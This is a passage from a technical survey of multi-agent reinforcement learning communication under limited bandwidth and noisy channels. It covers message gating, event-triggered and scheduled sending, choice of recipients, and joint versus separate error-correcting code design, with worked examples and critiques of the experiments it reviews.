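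A further group of methods sends a model's internal vectors instead of text. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, reviews eighteen of them, many of which need no training. These methods can save computation, because the sender does not have to write text and the receiver does not have to read it, but the vectors are large for a narrow link. One token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a typical internal vector has 4,096 numbers or more. At 32 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes 131,072 bits, as many as some 8,000 tokens, and nobody knows how much of that the receiver uses. Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, add a learned step that compresses the vectors, in what they call a feasibility study. For smaller networks, IMAC attempted to derive from a channel's capacity which information is worth sending. No work in the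 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) yet does this for language models.

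## Limited bandwidth: choosing when to send and to whom

Agents can also save bandwidth by sending fewer messages. This takes up to three decisions: whether an agent should send now, which agents may send when the channel has room for only a few, and which teammates should receive each message. In the five-robot team, a robot that has been waiting for ten steps need not send because it has nothing new to report. A robot about to enter the gap should send before the others, and only robots heading for the gap need to hear from it.

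### Why a learned gate stays open

A gate is a small network that decides at each step whether its agent sends or stays silent. IC3Net, an early example from Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, adds one to CommNet's average:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\, C\sum_{j' \neq j} g_{j'}\, h_{j'}, \qquad g_{j'} \in \{0,1\},$$

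where $C$ is a learned matrix and $g_{j'}$ is 0 if agent $j'$ stays silent. The gate reads the agent's hidden state and sets $g$ for the next step. No gradient passes through this choice, so the gate learns from reward alone, as messages do in RIAL.

Singh and colleagues trained predators to find a stationary prey under three reward schemes. The prey could also send messages, but it learned to keep quiet under all three. Predators sent messages almost all the time when they earned more if their teammates also reached the prey, and some of the time when their rewards were independent. Competing predators rarely sent messages and stopped once they reached the prey. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open in cooperative tasks, because training it slows learning. The gate also stayed open in the cooperative tasks that Canesse and colleagues used to test SLIM.

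This follows from the earlier result that full disclosure is at least as good as any other scheme when messages are free and perfect. A message that raises the expected return by 0.001 is still worth sending, and silence earns nothing. If each message costs $c$, training instead maximises

$$\mathbb E[R - cN],$$

where $N$ is the number of messages. An agent then does better to stay silent whenever its message would add less than $c$ to the return.

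Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, tested agents that send four-bit messages through a gate. They tested them with a communication cost, with a penalty on the gate's probability of opening, and with both.

| Training | Success | Bits per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.2% | 2,891 |
| Communication cost | 37.1% | 1,245 |
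| Penalty on opening the gate | 36.8% | 1,090 |
| Both | 38.8% | 800 |

Without a penalty, the gate did not reduce traffic below the roughly 2,800 bits used by agents that always communicated. The two penalties together cut traffic by 72%. The gain in success is close to the margins of error, but the agents clearly kept the important messages. A gate that opened at random used 1,400 bits and succeeded only 22.1% of the time, while agents that never communicated succeeded 13.8% of the time.

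A fixed price does not guarantee that a team stays within a quota. Farooq and Iqbal therefore also adjust the price $\lambda$ during training, according to how far the team's average use $\mathbb E[C]$ exceeds its budget $B$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \alpha(\mathbb E[C] - B)\big).$$

The penalty for communicating rises while the team is over its communication budget and falls while it is under. With this rule, the team exceeded the budget by less than 2% on average, compared with 8% for a fixed penalty on exceeding the budget, but training needed more careful tuning. *Early to Share, Late to Save* instead includes the number of messages the agent has left among the gate's inputs, so the gate can become more selective as the budget runs out.

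### Sending only what is worth enough

Reward gives a gate only indirect evidence about any one message. Gated-ACML, from Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agent Communication under Limited Bandwidth by Message Pruning*, uses the critic to label the situations in which communication is worthwhile:

1. The agents train with every gate open until the critic's estimates are reasonably accurate.
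2. For each observation, agent $i$'s policy produces an action with communication, $a_i^C$, and one without, $a_i^I$.
3. The critic estimates the difference in the team's return,
$$\Delta Q = Q(a_i^C, a_{-i}^C) - Q(a_i^I, a_{-i}^C),$$
where $a_{-i}^C$ are the teammates' actions with communication.
4. The gate learns to predict from the observation alone whether $\Delta Q$ exceeds a threshold $T$, and opens if the predicted probability is above one half.

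The threshold can also limit messages to a quota. To drop 80% of them, Mao and colleagues sort recent values of $\Delta Q$ and place $T$ above 80% of those values. In one test, this dropped 79% of messages. They also tried a moving average of $\Delta Q$ as the threshold, which adapts to changing conditions but does not fix the number of messages.

The formula varies only agent $i$'s own action, so if a message would help a teammate but leave the sender's action the same, $\Delta Q$ is zero and the gate learns to drop the message. Zuo and colleagues' measure avoids this weakness because it compares the teammates' actions with and without the message.

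In three traffic simulations, Gated-ACML with the moving threshold sent 24–30% as many messages as the same system without a gate, and earned more reward. Mao and colleagues think the dropped messages had been distracting the cars. But the cars also crashed more often. With sixteen cars, collisions rose from 7.2 to 11.3 per run, while the time to clear the junction fell from 66 steps to 49. Because the reward penalised delay heavily, it could rise even when collisions increased.

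### Sending when something has changed

A simpler approach is to send a message only when it differs enough from what the receiver already has. Control engineers call this event-triggered communication, as opposed to sending at fixed intervals. *Multi-Agent Event-Triggered LQG Control under Shared Communication Constraints* (2026) adds a penalty for each transmission to the usual penalties for errors and control effort. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learning systems that raise the threshold for sending when communication uses a lot of resources and lower it when coordination is critical.

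The clearest version for learned messages is temporal message control (TMC), from Zhang, Lin and Zhang (2020), in *Succinct and Robust Multi-Agent Communication With Temporal Message Control*. At each step $t$, the agent computes a message $m_t$ and broadcasts it if

$$\lVert m_t - m_{\text{sent}}\rVert \ge \delta \quad \text{or} \quad t - t_{\text{sent}} > w,$$

where $m_{\text{sent}}$ is the last message it sent, $t_{\text{sent}}$ is when it sent it, and $w$ is a time window. Otherwise it stays silent, and each receiver reuses its stored copy. A receiver discards any copy older than $w$ steps.

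Suppose each message is a single number, with $\delta = 1$ and $w = 3$.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New message | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Difference from last sent | – | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Sent? | first | no | no | change | no | no | no | timeout | no | change |
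| Receiver uses | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

The agent sends four messages instead of ten, and the receiver's number is always off by less than 1. The agent has to compare each new message with the last one it sent. Liu and colleagues' rule compares it with the previous step's message instead, which would miss the slow drift from 2.0 to 3.1 because no single step changes the number by more than 0.5.

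Even a small error in a stored message can change the receiver's action. In TMC, a message contains one number for each possible action, and the receiver adds these to its own Q-values. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the old message leads to totals of 2.8, 2.9 and 0.3, so the receiver picks the second action. The new message would have given 2.9, 2.8 and 0.3, making the first action best. They therefore add two terms to the training objective. One penalises messages that differ from other recent ones, and the other rewards a wide gap between the values of the best and second-best actions.

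On difficult StarCraft maps, TMC used 1.3 times less communication than VBC, an earlier method by the same researchers, and 3.7 times less than SchedNet, described below. The gap with SchedNet is partly because Zhang and colleagues set it to let about half the agents send at every step. TMC won about as often as VBC on the easier maps and more often on the hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested trained teams with simulated packet loss, based on recordings from a real Wi-Fi link. Average loss was 1.5%, 8.2% or 15.6%, depending on how busy the link was. At 15.6%, VBC and SchedNet won no battles on any of the four maps tested, while TMC still won many. Among messages lost within the time window, 93% differed from the last one delivered by less than 0.1, so TMC's stored copy was nearly as good. The other methods replaced lost messages with zeros, though they could also have stored old ones.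 The test therefore shows the value of keeping old messages more than the value of sending fewer.

Newer triggers are based on an agent's beliefs instead of its messages. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents searching for a target transmit when the entropy of their beliefs changes by more than a threshold. An agent that considers 64 squares equally likely has an entropy of 6 bits, and this falls to zero when the agent finds the target. But an agent that relies on entropy alone sends nothing when new evidence moves it in one step from certainty about one square to certainty about another, because its entropy stays the same.

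*When to Communicate* (Kaman, 2026) replaces IC3Net's gate with a rule that opens the link between two agents when their beliefs differ by more than a fixed KL divergence. In a predator–prey game on a 10-by-10 grid, IC3Net succeeded 88.6% of the time and the new rule 84.7–87.4%, depending on the threshold. On a 20-by-20 grid, the best of four thresholds gave 42% success, compared with 31% for IC3Net. This is modest evidence, with five runs per setting. The rule also requires each agent to know its teammate's beliefs from the previous step. On a real network, each agent would have to send its beliefs, which are eight numbers, at every step so that the agents could decide whether to send a 128-number message.

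### Deciding who may send

A shared channel may not have room for every agent that has something worth sending. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2019) proposed SchedNet for this case in *Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. SchedNet lets only $k$ of the $n$ agents broadcast at each step. Each agent's network turns its observation into a weight $w_i$, and the $k$ agents with the highest weights send. A variant draws the senders at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{w_i}$. Kim and colleagues note that agents can apply either rule without a central scheduler by listening before they transmit, as Wi-Fi devices do. A later section covers how such methods avoid collisions.

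Picking the highest weights provides no gradient, so a central critic, $Q(s, w)$, learns how the team's return depends on the weights, and its gradient trains the networks that produce them. The message encoders and policies train at the same time because receivers must handle messages from a changing set of senders.

In one test, four predators chased a moving prey and only one could send at each step. One predator saw a 5-by-5 area and the others 3-by-3 areas. Letting the predator with the highest weight send gave a 43% better result than having the predators take turns, while the random variant did little better than taking turns. Over 25 steps, the predator with the wider view sent 14 times and the others three or four times each. In a second task, where two agents guided each other to their destinations, the gain over taking turns was 32%. In both tasks the agents had lasting differences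 in what they could see or how far they had to go, so a fixed schedule that favoured one agent might have achieved part of the gain, but Kim and colleagues did not report that comparison.

A quota on senders can also delay urgent information, because an agent with something important to report may not be among those allowed to send. Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason SchedNet did worse than TMC even without packet loss. In Farooq and Iqbal's 2026 comparison, a scheduling method succeeded 26.5% of the time using 850 bits per episode, while their own gate succeeded 38.8% of the time using 800.

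### Deciding who receives

Broadcasting suits information that every agent needs. For other information, *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Ding, Huang and Lu, 2020) lets the receiver choose which teammates to ask. In its method, I2C, an agent looks at the teammates in view, sends a short request to those it expects to matter, and gets back an encoding of what each one sees.

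To learn which teammates matter, I2C uses a central critic during training. It calculates how agent $i$ should choose its action when it knows everyone else's actions, and how it should choose when it does not know agent $j$'s:

$$\mathcal I_i^j = \mathrm{KL}\big(P(a_i \mid a_{-i}, o)\ \|\ P(a_i \mid a_{-ij}, o)\big),$$

where $o$ is everyone's observations and $a_{-ij}$ leaves out the actions of both $i$ and $j$. Suppose a car should brake with probability 0.9 if it knows that another car is entering the junction, and 0.5 if it doesn't. The divergence is then 0.37 nats. For a car on a distant road, both probabilities are the same and the divergence is zero. A small network learns to predict from agent $i$'s own observation whether the divergence will exceed a threshold, and after training it decides whom to ask.

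Ding and colleagues tested I2C on seven agents that had to spread out over seven landmarks. Agents contacted more than 80% of the teammates in view early in an episode, while they were settling who would go where, and about 10% by the end. They occupied 6.1 landmarks on average, compared with 4.7 for agents that always contacted every teammate in view and 4.8 for agents that contacted about as many teammates as I2C but chose them at random. I2C was also used to filter TarMAC's messages at road junctions. It cut communication by 34% in the medium version, where success rose from 97.6% to 97.9%, and by 37% in the hard version, where success rose from 89.2% to 92.2%.

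Like the budget $\beta$, these figures do not measure radio time. A request and a reply take two transmissions and a round trip, and a teammate asked by three agents may have to reply three times instead of broadcasting once. Choosing recipients can even increase traffic. ATOC, an earlier method, groups agents with their neighbours, and one agent can belong to many groups. As a result, when Mao and colleagues applied it to Wi-Fi access points, it sent nearly four times as many messages as ordinary broadcasting in the larger network.

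Another approach is to learn a sparse graph of who communicates with whom. CommFormer's sparse version learns one graph during training and keeps it afterwards. In Canesse and colleagues' tests, a version with half the links gave lower and more variable results than the full graph. A fixed graph suits teams whose members always depend on the same partners. They left the sparse version out of the traffic experiments because the cars that need to communicate are those at the same junction, and these change from moment to moment. If any two cars may meet, a fixed graph with half the possible links leaves a car without a link from the car it needs to hear in about half of all meetings.

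Recent methods choose links dynamically. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy that selects which links to use at each step. Unlike attention, this saves transmissions, because agents send no messages over the links that the policy leaves out. LTS-CG, which Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues survey, builds its graph from information gathered in earlier steps, but it needs a central proxy. Wittner points out that in any sparse graph, information from a distant agent may have to pass through several others and so arrive late or not at all.

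### Data exchanged during training

Agents that learn in separate places also have to exchange training data, such as rewards and records of one another's actions. A method that makes agents send less while they act may not reduce this traffic.

*Cooperative Multi-agent RL with Communication constraints* (Xiong and Singh, January 2026) studies agents that can read shared training data only in occasional communication rounds. Between rounds, agents usually reuse old data and weight each record by how much more or less likely the new policy is than the old one to produce it. These weights become unreliable as the new policy moves away from the old one. Xiong and Singh instead use the latest gradient to predict the next several policies and collect data for all of them in advance, so the data come from policies close to the ones the agents actually reach.

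They proved that the number of rounds needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-3/4}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the most any one agent could still gain by changing only its own policy. For the earlier methods they compare, it grows as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ or faster. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of rounds by about 6 instead of at least 100. In more complex simulations, the method also performed nearly as well as unrestricted training, while standard algorithms with equally few rounds failed. But the guarantee covers only changes by one agent at a time, so it doesn't rule out the deadlock in the first section's toy case, where the sender always sends the same message and the receiver ignores it.

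### Fewer messages, costlier losses

A good gate drops the least valuable messages first, which raises the average value of those it sends. Mao and colleagues measured this effect on a small simulated network whose routers share out traffic.

| Messages dropped | 12% | 24% | 28% | 67% | 79% | 87% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | +8% | +14% | +5% | −9% | −14% | −19% | −59% |

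Dropping up to about a quarter of the messages helped, probably because they were mostly noise to the receivers. Dropping 87% lowered the reward by 19%, and dropping the remaining 13% lowered it by a further 41 percentage points. Each of those last messages was worth about fifteen times as much, on average, as the ones dropped before. (Some of the final fall may come from agents that had trained with messages having to act without any.)

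*Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes sparse communication as more robust to failures, interference and delays. That is plausible for interference, since fewer transmissions mean fewer collisions. But when a channel loses a fixed share of packets, valuable messages are lost too, and a sparse team has less redundancy to compensate. Zuo and colleagues' sparse StarCraft team, for example, performed badly when messages were deleted.

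In the TMC example, suppose the message at step 4 gets lost. An agent that sends at every step would correct the error at step 5, but the TMC sender has recorded 3.1 as sent, so it stays silent until the timeout at step 8. The receiver uses the old value of 2.0 at step 4, discards it at step 5, and has nothing from this sender until step 8, so the lost packet affects four steps instead of one.

A shorter time window limits the damage but uses more messages. The sender could also repeat each message. Sending all four twice would take eight transmissions, still fewer than ten. If losses were independent, this would cut the chance of losing a message from 15.6% to 2.4%. Losses on Wi-Fi tend to come in bursts, so the second copy would need to follow a little later to give the same protection.

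## Noise: learning codes and behaviour together

Sending every message twice guards against lost packets but does little against noise. If noise flips a bit in one copy, the copies conflict and the receiver cannot tell which is right. With three copies, it can take a majority vote. This scheme is called a repetition code, and it is the simplest error-correcting code. On a channel that flips each bit with probability 0.2, a vote over three copies recovers a bit correctly 90% of the time, and a vote over seven does so 97% of the time.

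In separate design, agents learn their behaviour as if the channel were perfect, and a standard error-correcting code then protects their messages. In joint design, they train over the noisy channel and learn the code together with the behaviour. The channel noise remains after training, unlike the noise in DIAL, which designers add for training and then remove.

### Three models of a noisy channel

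Tung and colleagues tested joint design on three standard channel models. In each, $m$ is what the sender transmits in one use of the channel and $\hat m$ is what the receiver gets.

- Bit flips (the binary symmetric channel): $\hat m = m \oplus n$, where $n$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ flips the bit $m$ when $n = 1$.
- Gaussian noise: $\hat m = m + n$, with $n \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$. If the sender's average power is 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is $1/\sigma^2$, or $-10\log_{10}\sigma^2$ in decibels (dB).
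- Bursty noise: $\hat m = m + n$, with $n \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$ in a quiet state and $n \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2+\sigma_b^2)$ in a loud one.

Bursty noise models a nearby transmitter that occasionally interferes. Many versions have separate probabilities for entering and leaving the high-noise state, so a burst can last. In Tung and colleagues' version, the next state is high-noise with probability $p_b$ (0.1 or 0.2) regardless of the current state, so a burst does not tend to persist.

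Gaussian noise turns into bit flips if the sender uses only the values +1 and −1 and the receiver keeps only the sign of each received value. The flip probability is then $Q(1/\sigma)$, where $Q(x)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $x$. It is 16% at 0 dB and 2.3% at 6 dB. A receiver that keeps the full value has more information, since 0.1 is weak evidence for +1 and 2.0 is strong evidence.

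### The case for separate design

Almost all current communication systems compress data in one module and protect it against noise in another, according to Gündüz, Wigger and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Source-Channel Coding*. The theoretical support for this is Shannon's separation theorem. Let $R(D)$ be the smallest number of bits per symbol from which a receiver can reconstruct a source with average distortion $D$, and let $C$ be the channel's capacity in bits per use. If the sender must convey $r$ source symbols per use, separate compression and error correction can achieve distortion $D$ whenever

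$$r\,R(D) < C,$$

and no scheme at all can achieve it when $r\,R(D) > C$. Joint design therefore has nothing to add, except possibly on the borderline. To apply this argument to a team of agents, a designer has to accept several premises:

- Messages are long. The theorem describes the limit of endlessly long blocks.
- Damage adds up symbol by symbol. The total distortion is the average over all symbols, using a measure fixed in advance.
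- The source and the channel have no memory, and the designer knows their statistics.
- There is one sender and one receiver.
- Behaviour learned over a perfect channel still works over the protected one. This is not part of the theorem, but it is reasonable if the code removes nearly all errors.

Robots that coordinate by radio do not meet most of these conditions. Their messages are short, and the damage from an error depends on where the robots are. What a robot observes next depends on how it responded to earlier messages, so the source has memory. Gündüz and colleagues explain that the theorem no longer holds in general when there are several senders or receivers.

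Not knowing the channel is a weaker argument against designing codes and behaviour separately. *PAC Learnability for Reliable Communication over Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2024) shows that engineers can use data to choose a decoding rule and a code rate that work reliably, without assuming anything about the channel's statistics.

Whether or not the theorem applies, separate design also lets designers retrain the agents without changing the radio, because one code can protect any message. Gündüz and colleagues think this modularity matters most in large networks, and that designers could give it up on single links with strict deadlines, such as video from a drone. They also point out that a separate code built for one noise level fails abruptly when the noise exceeds that level and gives no better results when the noise falls below it. Gündüz and Tung worked on both this survey and the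 guided-robot experiment below, so the survey is not an independent judgement of joint design.

### Short messages and unequal mistakes

Kostina and Verdú (2012), in *Lossy joint source-channel coding in the finite blocklength regime*, give a formula for what short messages cost. With $n$ uses of a channel and a tolerated failure probability $\epsilon$, the best code carries about

$$nC - \sqrt{nV}\,Q^{-1}(\epsilon)$$

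bits. The second term is a safety margin against an unlucky run of noise, and the dispersion $V$ measures how much the channel's luck varies. When the channel flips one bit in five, $C = 0.278$ and $V = 0.64$. For a 1% failure rate, 10,000 uses carry about 2,595 bits, or 93% of capacity. A thousand uses carry 219 bits (79%), and a hundred carry about nine (33%), give or take a few bits that the formula leaves out.

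A source can be unlucky too, when it produces something that is hard to compress. If $k$ source symbols have dispersion $V_s$, a joint code needs a margin of

$$\sqrt{nV + kV_s}\;Q^{-1}(\epsilon),$$

while separate codes need

$$\sqrt{nV}\,Q^{-1}(\eta) + \sqrt{kV_s}\,Q^{-1}(\zeta), \qquad \eta+\zeta = \epsilon.$$

The joint code needs one margin for both kinds of bad luck, which rarely occur together. When the two square roots are equal and $\epsilon$ is 1%, the separate margins total 57% more than the joint margin.

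If all messages are equally likely and all mistakes equally bad, however, $V_s$ is zero and the two formulas are the same. Joint design therefore helps with short messages only if some messages are more likely than others or some mistakes are worse than others. Unequal probabilities are common in practice. *Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) points out that even the best compressor does not make short messages equally likely, so a decoder that assumes they are performs worse than it could.

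How harmful an error is can matter more than how likely it is. Suppose a robot is waiting 90% of the time and moving otherwise, and reports its state in one bit over the same channel. A receiver that treats every report as true is right 80% of the time, while one that ignores the reports and always assumes "waiting" is right 90% of the time but drives into every moving robot. A "moving" report has only a 31% chance of being true, but the receiver should still act on it if missing a moving robot is more than 2.25 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. A decoder built to minimise errors would ignore the report because it counts both mistakes equally.

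### Sixteen moves in seven bits

In the experiment by Tung and colleagues, a guide sees a grid containing a scout and a treasure. The scout receives only what arrives over the channel. At each step the guide uses the channel seven times, and the scout then makes one of 16 moves (one or two squares in any of eight directions). The team loses a point for every step until the scout reaches the treasure, which earns 10 points.

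Sixteen equally likely moves require four bits. With a flip probability of 0.2, seven uses have a total capacity of $7 \times 0.278 = 1.95$ bits, so no code could deliver the moves reliably, even if the guide could save up many of them and encode them together. The standard choice for four bits in seven uses is the (7,4) Hamming code, which adds three check bits and corrects any single flip. It delivers the right move when at most one bit flips:

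$$0.8^7 + 7 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^6 = 0.58.$$

Four unprotected bits would arrive intact 41% of the time.

No other seven-bit code can deliver 16 equally likely messages intact more often than the Hamming code. Its 16 codewords and the 112 patterns one bit flip away from them make up all 128 possible seven-bit patterns, so none go unused. An agent that learns to do better here must be making its mistakes less harmful or choosing some moves more often than others.

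Giving similar codewords to similar moves can make mistakes less harmful. When the Hamming decoder fails, it is more likely to pick a codeword close to the right one. Each of the seven nearest codewords, which differ from the right one in three bits, comes up 4.6% of the time, compared with 1.5% for each of the seven that differ in four bits and 0.04% for the exact opposite. Suppose the treasure is far to the right and the guide sends "two squares right". If the designer has assigned codewords at random, the scout moves 1.10 squares to the right on average. If the nearest codewords stand for other moves that don't go left, and the opposite codeword stands for "two squares left", the average rises to 1.37.

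The guide could also use fewer instructions and protect each one better. The table assumes that a suitable code exists for each number of instructions and that all wrong instructions are equally likely.

| Instructions available | Delivered correctly | Average progress to the right per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (two squares left or right) | 97% | 1.87 squares |
| 4 (also up and down) | 83% | 1.55 squares |
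| 8 (also diagonals) | 67% | 1.25 squares |
| 16 (also single squares) | 58% | 1.10 squares |

A smaller set of instructions gets a distant scout closer faster, but if the set only allows moves of two squares, the scout may never land on the treasure. A good code would therefore keep all the necessary moves and give extra protection to those the guide uses most. The guide can tolerate some errors because it sees where each one takes the scout and can correct the course at the next step.

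### What joint training achieved

Tung and colleagues trained the guide and the scout from reward alone, with each treating the other as part of its environment and no gradients passing across the channel. They compared this with separate design, in which an agent first learned to reach the treasure on its own and a Hamming code then carried its chosen moves to the scout. In one version, codewords were assigned to moves at random. In the other, they were chosen by hand so that similar moves had similar codewords. Every training run lasted 500,000 episodes.

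With bit flips, jointly trained pairs found the treasure in fewer steps than either separate version. In one episode with a flip probability of 0.2, the channel flipped two bits of an instruction, and the scout moved one square diagonally when two squares straight would have been best, but still got closer to the treasure. At the next step, three flipped bits again led to a move close to the best one. The Hamming code assigns eight of the 128 patterns to each move, but the learned code assigned far more patterns to some moves than to others. That fits the calculation above, in which giving common moves more protection works better.

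The joint scheme's lead over separate design grew slightly when the scout also slipped to a random neighbouring square 5% of the time. Encoding and decoding took only slightly longer, at 323 microseconds on an ordinary processor compared with 286 for the separate scheme.

Joint training also outperformed separate design under Gaussian noise, between 0 and 23 dB. The guide could send either +1 and −1 or any real numbers with the same average power, and real numbers gave the best results. Joint training's lead was larger with bursty noise, particularly for guides restricted to +1 and −1. Increasing the channel uses from seven to ten helped these restricted guides most when the noise was strong.

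Tung and colleagues conclude that capacity is the wrong measure for this problem. Using real-valued signals instead of +1 and −1 raises the capacity only from about 0.49 to 0.50 bits per use at 0 dB, but from about 1 to 1.73 at 10 dB. Yet the scout gained more from real-valued signals when the noise was strong. The conclusion is sound in principle, because capacity concerns exact delivery over long blocks, but this comparison is less convincing because the two kinds of guide also used different learning algorithms. The guides that sent +1 and −1 used Q-learning, which has to choose among 128 separate signals. The real-valued guides used an actor-critic method, which can adjust a signal gradually, so some of the advantage of real-valued signals may come from easier training.

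They also cite the bursty channel as evidence, since bursts lower the average signal-to-noise ratio only slightly but increase the benefit of joint training. But they average in decibels, which obscures how bad a burst is. If the quiet state is at 10 dB and a burst hits one message in ten, the average is 8.4 dB, but the messages hit by bursts arrive at −6 dB.

### How strong a rival was the Hamming code?

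When the guide computed the shortest path exactly and sent each move with a Hamming code, the scout needed fewer steps than with any policy learned over the bit-flip channel, including the joint policy. Tung and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their Q-learning networks and the difficulty of learning through noise. The experiment shows that joint learning beats separate learning, but leaves open whether it beats a separate design with a well-trained policy. On a small grid, where the best path is easy to compute, the separate design is clearly better.

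The separate agents were also at a disadvantage because they learned their behaviour without noise. A fairer baseline would have kept the Hamming code and trained the agent with the remaining decoding errors, so that it could learn to prefer moves for which a decoding error does little harm. Another would have combined a standard code with a smaller set of instructions, as in the table above.

The often-cited coding gains come from a different task, without a robot. A sender had to convey an arbitrary message over seven real-valued uses of a Gaussian channel, and the receiver had to identify it. On average, the actor-critic method that trained the real-valued guides beat the Hamming code by 1.24 dB, plain policy gradients by 2.58 dB, and policy gradients with an added critic by 3.70 dB.

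If these are savings in power, as decibel gains usually are, 3.70 dB means the learned code needs less than half the power. Better codes are unlikely to account for all of that, because geometry limits how far apart the signals can be. In seven dimensions, at most 14 directions can all be at least a right angle apart, so among 16 signals of equal energy some pair must be closer. That limits the advantage over a Hamming code to 0.67 dB at low error rates, if the receiver decodes the Hamming code from the real numbers it gets. If it first rounds each number to a bit, the Hamming code loses up to another 1.76 dB. Two of the three reported gains exceed even the sum of these, 2.43 dB. Much of the difference probably comes from how the receiver decoded the Hamming code and how Tung and colleagues calculated the average.

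Tung and colleagues used only two agents and one link, and the scout depended on that link completely. They left channels with several users to future work.

### Learned codes that correct errors

The earlier rendezvous experiment that Tung and colleagues criticised includes a fairer separate design. In *Learning-based physical layer communications for multi-agent collaboration* (Mostaani, Simeone and colleagues, 2018), two agents on a 4-by-4 grid try to step onto a corner square at the same moment. They earn a reward of 3 if they arrive together and 1 if only one of them arrives. In the separate scheme, each agent sends its position using a standard code that encodes four bits as seven, and learns its moves from the other agent's decoded position, which is sometimes wrong. In the joint scheme, the agents learn both their moves and their seven-bit messages.

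The standard code did well when the channel flipped 5% of bits. At higher error rates, the joint scheme overtook it after enough training, and at 20% the separate agents got worse with more training. This suggests that joint learning is worth its longer training mainly on noisy channels.

Mostaani and colleagues also found that, even without noise, the agents' six-bit messages carried almost 30% less information about position than a full report would. The agents used the same message for squares at the same distance from the goal, and for squares so far away that the difference hardly mattered. Messages differed in more bits when confusing them would do more harm, such as when one agent needed to know that the other was close to the goal. The agents learned this technique, which engineers call unequal error protection, from reward alone.

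The criticism that silent agents would earn more than this scheme still applies. No square is more than six moves from the goal, so two agents able to count steps could wait beside it and enter together on the sixth move. Mostaani's agents had no step counter, but a task that can be solved so easily without messages is a poor test of communication.

Agents can also learn a textbook error-correcting code. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023), a longer version of the comparison by Vanneste and colleagues, shows the codes that the ten agents learned on the channel that flips bits. One bit is enough to identify one of the two numbers, but correcting a flip takes three. With DIAL's Gaussian noise, in both the original and the straight-through version, the agents chose two messages that could still be told apart after any single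 flip. Three-bit messages have this property only if they differ in every position, as 010 and 101 do, so the agents had in effect learned a repetition code.

The Gumbel-softmax agents found similar codes, but these overlapped in a few cases because the sender stays random after training. Agents trained by plain straight-through estimation sent the same message for both numbers. They lacked the internal noise that, according to the paper, makes a sender try different messages, and the channel's flips were evidently not enough to have this effect.

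This channel never flips more than one bit, so a three-bit code can correct every error. On a channel that flips each bit independently with probability 0.2, the same code would fail about 10% of the time.

### Noise-trained teams

Few later experiments have tested larger teams on noisy channels. Noise is often left out even in network management, where agents control routers and radio channels. *Applications of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication in Network Management* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 28 systems with communicating agents, of which only five treat noise as a constraint. Liu and colleagues describe the guided-robot work as a foundation for later research, but most of the later methods in their review of damaged messages concern attackers.

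One exception is HetNet, a graph network for teams whose members have different sensors and abilities. Seraj, Paleja and colleagues present it in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026). In the noise test, two robots search a 5-by-5 grid for a prey, each seeing only its own square, and a third robot, which sees nothing, has to catch it. The robots exchange 16-bit messages over a channel that flips bits throughout training.

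At a signal-to-noise ratio of 3.24 dB, the team did only 4.57% worse than over a perfect channel. By Seraj and colleagues' formula, noise at this level flips just 2% of bits, so about 72% of messages arrive without error, although they call the ratio poor. When noise was stronger than the signal, the team did about as badly as a team that couldn't communicate, which needs around 20 steps.

Performance fell much more when noise increased with distance, even at high signal-to-noise ratios. Seraj and colleagues conclude that the network is sensitive to noise that changes during training. But their formula divides the signal strength by the distance between robots, which also makes the noise stronger overall. At 3.24 dB, robots three squares apart lose 12% of their bits instead of 2%, which could account for part of the fall. The results show that a team trained with noise can tolerate light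 noise. They don't show that it protects its messages better than a standard code would, because the study used three random seeds and did not make that comparison.

### Choosing what to protect

A designer can take the cost of mistakes into account without learning the whole code. Gündüz and colleagues note that software can select the information a task needs and leave error correction to the standard layers below. *RAVEN* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to the selection step, with messages of only four symbols and an error-free channel.

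RAVEN groups a sender's situations according to how they change the receiver's choice. For example, a receiver might have to choose between left and right in two situations, A and B. On one side of an obstacle, left is better by 2 points in A and right is better by 2 in B. On the other side, the reverse is true. RAVEN compares A and B separately for each position of the receiver, so it gives them different symbols. The receiver observes which side it is on, so the same symbol can mean "left" on one side and "right" on the other. A method that compared averages over both sides would give A and B the same symbol, because the two moves are equally good on average in both situations.

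There are 611,501 ways to group 12 types of situation under four symbols, and RAVEN checks all of them. It then fixes the sender's code and trains the receivers to use it. In tests against five recent methods, RAVEN earned the highest return on seven of eight navigation tasks. When Sun and colleagues compared situations by their averages instead, the gain from communication fell by 83%.

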